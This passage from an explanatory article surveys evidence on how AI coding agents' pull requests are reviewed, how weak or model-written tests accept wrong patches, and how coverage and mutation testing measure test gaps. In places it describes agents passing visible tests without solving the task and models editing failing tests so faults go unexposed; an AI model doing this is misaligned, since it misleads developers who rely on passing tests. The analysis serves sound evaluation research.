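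Managers can reliably report whether their company had a major outage, what its review policy is and whether releases have become faster (79% in the Undo survey said they had not). They are less reliable on percentages of code or defects, because many of their companies don't count them. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organizations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said they track no code review metrics.

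Data that companies collect automatically avoids some of these problems. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) used two years of data from 22,000 developers and found that 60% of AI-generated code is now accepted into codebases, while bugs, incidents and rework are rising faster than output. Faros sells engineering analytics, and other changes at companies that adopted AI could also have contributed to the trend. The 60% figure doesn't measure how much of the accepted code anyone read.

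### What the repositories record

Public repositories record who opened, reviewed and merged each change. Most studies of agents use AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. Its set of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular projects covers five agents and ends in July 2025, so the results come from much weaker agents than those available now.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review at all for 61.4% of these pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite this as the share without human review, but that share is higher, because many of the others had only AI reviewers. Recalculated from Duma and colleagues' counts, the figures are:

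| Recorded review | Agent PRs, all repositories | Agent PRs, shared repositories | Human PRs, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the "shared" repositories, which contain pull requests from both agents and people, an agent's change was about as likely as a person's to have a recorded human review. The very low figure across all repositories therefore depends a lot on where people used agents. It also depends heavily on Codex, which opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's.

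A recorded review can be superficial. Duma and colleagues counted comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. In the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's changes. The records can also miss a careful review, since a developer can read every line and merge the change without leaving a comment.

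More recent data suggests that checking has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked a different collection of repositories. The share of agent pull requests merged without human review was over 50% in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen toward the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. However, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes may therefore get more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

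Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. More changes can get a review even as each review becomes lighter. Companies can also deliberately let a much higher share of their code merge unread. At Vercel, 58% of pull requests in the largest repository merge without human review.

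Merge rates give some idea of what reviewers accept. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 71.5% of the agent pull requests in AIDev merged, from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. In Kraishan's human sample, 76% merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 84% of agents' documentation changes merged but only 64% of their bug fixes, the work that self-testing loops seem best suited to.

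A merge is weak evidence that the code is right. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests in which merging was a poor indicator of code quality. Rejection is also ambiguous. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, which found that some were rejected because of the project's workflow rather than a failure by the agent.

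Outcomes after the merge are more informative. Kraishan looked for signs that developers had reverted, or undone, a change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were not statistically distinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan searched only the file that each pull request had changed most, looking for commit messages that looked like reverts, and so missed faulty code that developers rewrote without labeling the change a revert. Users also choose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have received easier ones.

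Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked instead for later pull requests that repaired a specific merged change. Two people labelled a sample of possible repairs, and a language model labelled the rest. The researchers rechecked a sample of the repairs the model had identified and found that 90% were correct. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes had such a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data but the highest repair rate in this study, at 5.5% in the full sample of agent changes. Developers may have corrected its mistakes instead of undoing the whole change.

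The same agent that wrote the faulty change opened 69.6% of the repairs. People may have noticed the faults and asked the agent to fix them, so this doesn't show that agents find their own mistakes. Both studies also miss any fault that nobody noticed in time, and weak review or tests would make such faults more common.

The 81% and 89% figures count organizations that reported at least one incident, so they can be high even when few changes need repair. Suppose a company merges 100 agent-written changes, each with an independent 3.68% chance of needing a repair. The chance that at least one needs it is 1 − 0.9632¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. At the human rate of 2.34%, it is about 91%. Most repairs don't follow an outage, so incidents are rarer per change than repairs, but large companies merge thousands of changes. The 81% figure could therefore occur whether agents are worse than people, equally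 good or somewhat better.

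## What a passing test run establishes, and how weak tests admit wrong fixes

A change can pass CI and still do the wrong thing, which is the failure that worries Spotify most. This can happen because a pass shows only that the code's results matched the tests' oracles on the inputs tried, in the environment where the tests ran. If the oracles are right, the code is correct on those inputs, but the run gives no direct evidence about any others.

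An order between 0 and 1,000 euros can have 100,001 different totals, counted in cents. The original fault, `total > 100`, gives the wrong price for exactly one of them. The patch with `total > 99` gives the wrong price for 99, from 99.01 to 99.99 euros. A thousand tests at random amounts in this range, each checked against the correct expected price, would miss the original fault about 99% of the time and the faulty patch about 37% of the time. Someone who knows the shop's rule can expose both with two tests, at 99.99 and 100 euros. The number of passing tests therefore means little unless you know how they were chosen.

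*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes additional tests as one-sided evidence. A single failure against a correct oracle proves a patch wrong, but passing shows only that the patch handled the tests run so far. It's still reasonable to trust code more after a pass, by an amount that depends on how often the agent gets such tasks right and how many of its mistakes the tests catch.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

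Let *q* be the chance that one attempt is correct, and *d* the share of faulty attempts that the tests reject. In the terms used earlier, *d* is the suite's detection rate on the faults this particular agent makes. Assume for now that correct attempts always pass. Then a fraction *q* of all attempts are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) are faulty and pass anyway, so:

P(faulty | accepted) = (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *q*]

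Suppose the tests reject half of all faulty attempts (*d* = 0.5). On a fairly easy task, with *q* = 0.7, 70 of every 100 attempts are correct and pass, and 15 of the 30 faulty ones also pass, so about 18% of accepted patches (15 of 85) are faulty. On a hard task, with *q* = 0.1, 10 correct attempts and 45 of the 90 faulty ones pass, so about 82% of accepted patches (45 of 55) are faulty, even though the tests reject the same share of faulty attempts.

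Retrying makes this worse. On the hard task, each attempt has a 55% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, all five fail only about 2% of the time (0.45⁵), so the loop accepts a patch within five attempts about 98% of the time.

| Result on the hard task | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch accepted | 10% | 18% |
| Faulty patch accepted | 45% | 80% |
| Nothing accepted | 45% | 2% |

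The extra attempts add 8 percentage points of correct patches and 35 points of faulty ones. A developer who sees only that the loop now almost always finishes could easily mistake this for progress. The tests would have to reject nearly 98% of faulty attempts, instead of half, to bring the faulty share on the hard task down to the easy task's 18%.

These numbers are illustrative, and real attempts in a loop aren't independent, because the model gets feedback on why the previous one failed. This feedback can raise *q*, because a line such as "expected 90, got 100" points the model to the boundary. It can also lower *d*, since the model can write code that fits the values it has been given. And if the model misinterprets the task the same way every time, five attempts help little more than one. The formula still applies to each attempt with its own *q* and *d*, but the 98% may be far off.

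In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied repeated attempts on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises with limited tests. Resampling cannot reduce the chance that the tests accept a wrong solution, so more computing power cannot raise accuracy above a ceiling, which is 18% in the hard example. Models that solved fewer exercises on the first try also had more wrong solutions accepted, so *d* tends to be lower where *q* is low. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

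*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier study of repeated sampling, notes that unit tests can reject correct code as well as accept faulty code. If the tests also rejected a fifth of correct attempts, the faulty share of accepted patches would rise from 18% to 21% on the easy task and from 82% to 85% on the hard one.

### Wrong fixes that passed tests written by people

A team can't measure *q* or *d* without the correct program. Researchers can estimate how many wrong patches pass the tests by using SWE-bench, where every task includes the fix that the project's developers made. Each task's tests come from the same pull request as the fix. Developers wrote them to check that fix and had no reason to make them reject every wrong alternative.

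Most of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent gets the code and a description of the issue, but doesn't see the tests used to grade its patch. In a self-testing loop, the agent can usually see the tests, so it has more opportunity to pass them without solving the problem. The benchmark results may therefore understate the risk in these loops.

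Wang and colleagues, whose SymPy example appeared earlier, examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue, so the researchers first ran each project's whole test suite. They found that 7.8% of the accepted patches broke something that the developers' fix did not. In one case, an agent working on Django, a web framework, restored an old format for encoding session data that the existing decoder could not read. Django already had a test that caught this, but the benchmark hadn't run it. Running the full suite before a merge is an easy way to avoid this kind of mistake.

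Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for faults that the full suite missed. It prompts a language model to write tests that pass on one of two patches and fail on the other, then runs each test 20 times per patch to discard unreliable ones. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the accepted agent patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes.

Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify how the code should behave where the patches differed. For example, one issue was about getting Matplotlib, a plotting library, to save figures without an error. After reloading, the agent's version lost the figure's link to its drawing surface and the developers' version kept it, but the issue didn't mention reloading. Half of the 22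 wrong patches passed every test in the project. Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample and the full test runs that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong. The estimate counts none of the undecided cases as wrong, so the true share could be higher.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stronger tests for all 500 tasks and reran 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

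One of the tasks asked for a change to how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line client. Django was to pass the database password through `PGPASSWORD`, an environment variable, which is a setting that one program hands to another when starting it. The function that starts the client, `subprocess.run`, accepts only text in environment variables. The developers therefore converted the password to text, and 25 accepted patches did not:

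```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # the developers' fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # without the conversion
```

The original test used the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so both versions gave the same result. With the number 123456 as the password, the second version fails. The original test ran the faulty line and had a correct oracle, but its input didn't trigger the fault. Yu and colleagues don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the task, so an agent had to work out from the surrounding code that they might occur, as it often must in real projects.

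The same test had other gaps. In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the test replaces the real client with a stand-in that always succeeds, and that it starts with no `PGPASSWORD` set. They made a faulty version of the fix that skipped error checking and broke when `PGPASSWORD` already had a value, and it passed the test. Such a fault could get through CI and appear only on a server with a different configuration.

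In their preprint, Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the patches that their tests rejected. They found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. One logic error involved the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a new record, so it should require only permission to add records, but an agent's patch also required permission to change them. None of the original tests tried a user who could add records but not change them.

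The researchers did not check all 2,184 rejections individually, so the figure of one in five depends on the quality of the new tests. They did inspect the tests for every task, and in 53 tasks they corrected or removed tests that required details specific to the developers' fix. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Li and colleagues tested the ten highest-ranked agents whose patches were available, using their tool for strengthening tests, first named STING and later PROBE. The tool rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those previously accepted, and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. They inspected 66 of the rejected patches and found only one doubtful rejection.

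| Study | Agents | Accepted patches | Share found wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 877 | About 11% | Full test runs and a sample checked by hand |
| Yu and colleagues | 30 | 11,041 | 19.8% (15.2% without the 53 tasks) | New tests, inspected for every task |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | About 3,850 | 8.5% | New tests, with a sample of rejections checked by hand |

The studies used different agents and methods, which explains part of the spread. But new tests can also miss a lot. Li and colleagues ran an older tool, UTBoost, on the same ten agents' patches. It rejected 129 patches, and their own tool had rejected only 14 of those. Together, the two tools rejected 11.5% of accepted patches, and a third tool might have found more to reject.

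The results also give a rough estimate of *d*. TRAE, an agent running on the Doubao-Seed-Code model, scored 78.8% on the original tests in both of the larger studies, but 62.2% on Yu and colleagues' tests and 72.4% on Li and colleagues'. If 62.2% is its true rate of correct patches, 37.8% of its attempts were faulty and the original tests rejected 21.2%, so *d* is about 0.56. If the true rate is 72.4%, *d* is about 0.77. This assumes that every patch the original tests rejected was wrong, but it suggests that the 0.5 in the example wasn't wildly pessimistic, even for tests that people wrote and OpenAI screened.

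The formula also predicts that when an agent rarely succeeds, more of its accepted patches will be wrong. An older result fits this. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Aleithan and colleagues (2024) examined an agent that appeared to solve 12.47% of the original, unscreened SWE-bench. Weak tests had let through 31.08% of its apparent successes, and another 32.67% involved solutions that had leaked into the task. Removing both groups left a success rate of 3.97%. The result covers only one agent paired with one model, and the unscreened tasks may also have had worse tests.

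### What maintainers would merge

A patch can also pass its tests and still be one the project wouldn't want. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents wrote for 95 tasks. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

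METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so their decisions depend a good deal on personal judgement. METR corrected for this by dividing each merge rate by 68%. After this correction, the agents' merge rate was still on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

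This doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were faulty, because maintainers could also reject a patch for poor code quality, which covers wordy code and departures from the project's conventions. Their other reasons included failing to solve the problem and breaking something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many problems moved from failing the tests to poor code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models. The 8 to 20% from the test-strengthening studies is a better guide than METR's half to the share of passing patches that do the wrong thing.

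The comparison with people is unequal because the agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while the human fixes had already been through review. Maintainers were also judging old issues without CI results, although METR told them the patches had passed automated tests. The gap ranged from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one person did all the reviewing. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the objections.

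The newest of the study's five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores. The difference in yearly improvement was 9.6 percentage points across all five models, but 4.1 points, and not statistically significant, among those that were state of the art at release.

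In June 2026, Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark built around the same question. It scores changes against criteria that maintainers of 36 projects helped to write. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model at the time on the benchmark's hardest subset, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. That subset is deliberately difficult, so the score can't show whether the gap METR measured on ordinary issues has narrowed.

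### Finding the gaps with coverage and mutation testing

Strengthening a weak test suite requires finding out which tests it lacks and adding them. Coverage tools record which parts of a program run during the tests. Line coverage is the share of lines that run, and branch coverage is the share of possible condition outcomes that occur. A single test at 50 euros runs two of the three lines in the body of the discount function and one of its two branches. Adding a test at 150 euros brings both measures to 100%.

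Coverage can reveal code that no test runs, but high coverage doesn't mean the tests would fail if the code were wrong. Low coverage is still a useful warning, and it is common even in respected projects. In the 211 tasks for which Li and colleagues added tests, the developers' tests ran an average of only 40.8% of the lines in the part of the code relevant to the fix. The new tests raised this to 51.6%.

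Mutation testing checks whether the tests notice errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small planted error, and runs the test suite on every copy. A copy with a planted error is a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and if all tests pass, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. For the corrected discount function, with `total >= 100` and correct oracles throughout, five mutants might give these results:

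| Planted error | Tests at 50 and 150 | With 100 added | With 99.99 also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | killed | killed |
| `100` becomes `101` | survives | killed | killed |
| `100` becomes `99` | survives | survives | killed |
| Condition is always true | killed | killed | killed |
| Condition is always false | killed | killed | killed |
| Mutation score | 40% | 80% | 100% |

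Line and branch coverage are 100% in all three columns, but the mutation score rises from one column to the next. Each surviving mutant also points to a missing test. The third mutant, for instance, starts the discount at 99 euros, much like the faulty patch `total > 99`.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If every price is a whole number of cents, `total > 99.99` gives the same result as `total >= 100` for every valid order. Someone who doesn't recognise this could spend time looking for a test that doesn't exist, or add one with an amount such as 99.995, which will never occur in a real order.

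Yu and colleagues used both methods. In the first stage, their tool has a model write tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and remove requirements that only that fix would meet. The tool then finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and has a model write tests for any that haven't run. In the second stage, a model writes plausible patches that pass the original tests but contain a subtle error. Three models vote on whether each patch behaves differently from the developers' fix. For every wrong patch that still passes, the tool has a model write a test that rejects it.

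| Tests in use | Tasks where an accepted patch fails | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With coverage | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With coverage and mutation | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the gain came from showing a capable model the correct fix and asking it for more tests. Coverage added only 8 tasks, and mutation testing added 53. In the `PGPASSWORD` case, the original test had already run the faulty line, which suggests why coverage added so few. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task, so price is unlikely to stop a company from trying something similar on important code.

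How often tests miss a planted error also depends on the kind of error. Li and colleagues planted some errors using 32 fixed rules, such as swapping `>` and `>=`, and had a model invent other plausible mistakes. The tests missed at least one rule-based error in 50 of the 500 tasks and at least one model-written error in 380. Altogether, they missed at least one error in 77% of tasks. This figure measures gaps in the tests, not how often agents make such mistakes. More than half of the missed errors changed a condition, the same kind of code as the shop's `total > 100`.

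The researchers then examined the gaps in a sample of 77 tasks. In 56%, the tests covered too few inputs. In 19%, they did not run a path through the code that the fix had also changed, and in 17% they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. In the remaining 8%, they missed something in the environment, as with the existing `PGPASSWORD`.

Some faults lie outside the function an agent edits. One Django issue asked for a change to the output of `escape()`, which makes text safe to put on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, takes that output and has to undo the change before it turns web addresses into links. The developers updated both functions, but TRAE updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the original test checked only that function. Li and colleagues' new test ran text through both functions and checked the final link. Of the 66 rejected patches they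 inspected, 41% failed end-to-end tests like this one.

These projects planted errors in a fix already known to be good. An ordinary team with a new patch has to plant them in the patch itself, which may already be wrong. If a mutant survives, the tests can't distinguish it from the patch, and somebody who knows the specification has to decide which is right. If nobody does, the tests may end up enforcing the faulty behavior, as could happen in LLMLOOP's fifth step. This leaves open whether coverage and mutation scores are any guide when a model writes the tests for its own code.

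Even tests written to catch known mistakes miss many of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. The researchers started with 484 wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, and turned confirmed examples of wrong behaviour into new tests. They kept a new test only if the developers' fix and all the other acceptable patches passed it. The final tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches, or 55%. The researchers added no tests to 81 tasks, usually because they had no correct patch other than the developers' fix to check a new test against.

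### When stronger tests reject correct fixes

That precaution is necessary because a test can also be too strict. In one of the tasks that Yu and colleagues had to correct, pytest crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of binary data. The developers fixed this with a function that displays such data safely, and cut the text off at 42 characters. The issue didn't specify a length, and the function's default is 240. The model that wrote the new tests had seen the developers' fix and added a check that the text was no longer than 42 characters. A patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

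The 10.6% that Yu and colleagues call a false-negative rate is the share of tasks affected (53 tasks). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is different from the share of correct patches that the tests would reject, which could be higher or lower.

People write overly strict tests too. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task was to make pylint, a linter for Python, include type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed before any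 test ran.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500. METR's maintainers looked at a few patches that the tests had rejected and found a valid one in only 1 of 27 tasks, though METR hadn't chosen those at random either.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after the audit, partly because every leading model it tested could recall some of the tasks or fixes from training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. A review by investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks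 are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

The flaws included overly strict tests and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. Tests that checked too little were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found at least one wrongly accepted patch in 97 of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests were weak enough to make the task unsound, while Yu and colleagues counted a task if even one incorrect patch, from up to 13 agents, passed its tests. They also sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed. OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are more useful for finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak.

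Loosening an overly strict test can let wrong patches pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro as having tests that require more than the issue does. The researchers had a model loosen those tests, and 61% of the patches that had failed only because of them then passed. As a comparison, they made the model loosen unflagged tests, and 29% of the patches that had failed only because of those tests then passed. Some patches that pass only after a test is loosened may therefore be wrong, so a repaired test needs checking against both wrong patches and correct alternatives.

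Li and colleagues automated part of this check. They rewrote the developers' fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning `a < b` into `b > a`, and discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version. A model also screened out tests that seemed tied to one implementation. The two steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. Rewriting alone wouldn't have caught the 42-character limit, because every rewritten version would still cut the text off at 42. The limit can be caught only by comparison with the issue, where nobody asked for one.

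In the shop example, tests that check the price for orders of 99.99, 100 and 150 euros accept any code that charges the right price for those orders, however it is structured. A test that requires a helper function called `apply_discount` would reject some of that code. In a self-testing loop, an agent whose first patch charged the right price but lacked that function would have to guess the name, read it in the test output or keep trying until it reached its limit.

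## When the same model writes the code and the tests

In most of the studies above, the tests were written either by developers or by a model that had access to the correct fix. In a self-testing loop, the agent often writes tests for its own change without a correct fix to compare it with, so the tests can repeat the mistakes in its code.

### How a mistake gets from the code into the test

A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything already in the conversation influences what comes next. Suppose a model misreads a requirement, such as the shop's "100 euros or more", and writes code that follows the misreading. That code then influences the tests the model writes. Each test needs an expected result for some input, which the model can work out from the task description or from what the code would return. If it uses the code, the test passes and records the mistake as the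 intended behaviour.

A model can also repeat its mistake in the tests without seeing the code. If the wording of a task leads it to misread the task once, it may well do so again in a new conversation. Hiding the code keeps the test's author from copying the mistake, but not from misreading the task the same way. Preventing that requires giving the author better information or having the tests written by a person or system that makes different mistakes.

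### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, of the University of Luxembourg, call the copying "error propagation" and measured it in *On the risk of coding before testing*, from July 2026. To collect realistic mistakes, they had five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each write ten solutions to every task in three collections of short Python exercises (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). They kept solutions that ran without crashing but gave a wrong result on at least one of the benchmark's tests, and dropped any that failed more than half, since almost any test would expose those. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

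The models then wrote tests in a new conversation, given only the task description, only the faulty code, or both. They could repair tests that didn't compile, but they were never asked to make a failing test pass.

Adding the code to the description lowered the share of faults detected by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 13.2 points on average. Giving the models only the code lowered it by 15.1 points. The difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant for any model. Once the models could see the code, the description made almost no difference, even though only the description stated what the program should do.

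Another experiment imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant, in which the user asks for a program and then for tests. The researchers inserted the stored faulty solution as the model's first reply, so every comparison used the same faults. Tests written in that conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the description alone. The difference was significant for all five models, including the two that reasoned step by step before answering.

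More careful prompting didn't close the gap. The researchers had the model summarise the code first, reason about the expected behaviour before writing tests (chain-of-thought), or write tests and then answer questions meant to expose errors in them (chain-of-verification). All three approaches stayed roughly 13 to 16 points behind tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. A model that treats the code as evidence of what the user wants can reason at length and still write tests that expect whatever the code does.

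For the MBPP tasks, the researchers also used deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions. Tests written from these still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the full description plus the code.

### Right input, wrong answer

The 14% and 25% figures combine two steps: finding an input that triggers the fault and knowing the correct result for that input. Hamidi and colleagues measured these steps separately in September 2026, using the same five models. Konstantinou and Papadakis worked on this study too.

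The models wrote 233,300 programs for four Python benchmarks. Some programs were based on the original task descriptions and others on deliberately flawed versions, which produced a wider range of mistakes. Comparison with reference solutions showed that 73,785 were faulty. The researchers removed 43,272 of these faults, or 59%, because at least a quarter of the available tests triggered them. From the rest they kept the hardest fault for each task and model, which left 6,066.

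Hamidi and colleagues conclude that most faults in model-written code are easy to catch. For about 16% of the faults, more than 99% of the tests triggered the fault. This is reassuring about crude mistakes, but it only measures how many inputs triggered each fault. A team would still need correct oracles to notice the wrong output.

For the 6,066 hard faults, the models wrote a large pool of tests. The researchers drew 100 random suites from it for each fault and each of three criteria: line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score. They added a test to a suite only if it improved the criterion, and stopped when the suite scored as well as the whole pool. On average, the suites triggered 32.9% of faults with line coverage, 38.9% with branch coverage and 32.2% with mutation score, but detected only 1 to 2%. When a suite ran an input that produced a wrong output, the test's oracle usually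 accepted that output. The gap was largest for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where suites triggered 77 to 81% and detected at most 1%.

The researchers then kept the inputs that had triggered faults but replaced the expected results with new ones, which the models wrote from the task description without seeing the code. In the suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by an average of about 6.6 percentage points. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, detection rose from 1% to 28.6%, although the inputs had triggered 77% of those faults.

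Detection did not change in the suites chosen by line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to having replaced only the expected results and not the inputs. But they did the same in the mutation-selected suites, where detection improved, so this doesn't explain the difference. The first study is therefore better evidence than this one for an average gain from hiding the code.

The two studies report detection rates of 14% and 1 to 2% for tests written with the code in view. One reason for the gap is that Hamidi and colleagues chose harder faults and ran only small selections of the tests the models had written. They also used the test-writing tool with its default settings, while the first study limited it to repairing compilation errors. If the default settings led models to "repair" failing tests, the models would have removed the tests that exposed a fault.

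Neither figure estimates how often a loop catches its own mistakes in a real project. Both studies used short Python tasks, mostly small and inexpensive models, and faults the researchers chose because they were hard to find. The studies also shared a research group, a set of models and a test-writing tool, so the second study is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

### Why coverage and mutation scores looked good anyway

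In *On the risk of coding before testing*, average line coverage was between 95 and 99% for nearly every combination of model and prompt, whether the tests were relatively good or poor at detecting bugs. It was lower, between 83 and 96%, only when models wrote tests from the code alone. Line coverage measures only which lines the tests run, so it would be just as high if every expected result were wrong.

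Mutation testing plants errors in a program and measures whether the tests detect the change in behaviour. Hamidi and colleagues counted a planted error as caught if it made the program's output differ from that of the unaltered program, so their results reflect the choice of inputs but not the quality of the oracles, which were the main weakness. They also suggest that planted errors, which usually change an operator or a value, don't resemble the mistakes models make when they misunderstand a task.

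Ordinary mutation tools do run the oracles, but they have to start with a suite that passes on the current code, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a test failed due to the planted error. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that when the current code is already wrong, the tests that expose the fault fail and have to be left out before the measurement begins. The score then covers only the remaining tests, all of which pass despite the fault.

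Zhao and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond short Python exercises. They used 318 methods (functions belonging to a class) with real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote more than 100,000 tests, some from the faulty version of each method and some from the corrected one. When the models worked from correct code, coverage and mutation scores helped show which model wrote better tests, but were much less useful for choosing between suites from the same model. When the models worked from faulty code, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests would expose the bug. The number of tests in a suite was little help in either case.

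These scores therefore make sense for regression tests of code that already works, but nobody yet knows whether an agent's new code works.

### Results with stronger models

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, March 2026) reported more encouraging results. Its benchmark has 173 faulty programs that models wrote for difficult programming-contest problems. Each program passes 10 to 90% of the official tests. The researchers gave twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, a problem and a faulty program, told them the program had a bug, and asked for one test that exposed it.

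| | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidi and colleagues, hard faults | 32–39% | 1–2% | about 3–6% |
| VIBEPASS, average of 12 models | 63.8% | 61.3% | 96% |
| VIBEPASS, Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 100% |

The models in VIBEPASS had more trouble finding an input that exposed a bug than working out the correct output for that input, the reverse of what Hamidi and colleagues found. The difference probably comes partly from VIBEPASS's models, which were stronger and used high reasoning effort, and partly from its contest problems, which state their rules precisely. The instructions also matter, because a model told that the program is wrong should be less likely to copy the program's output into a test.

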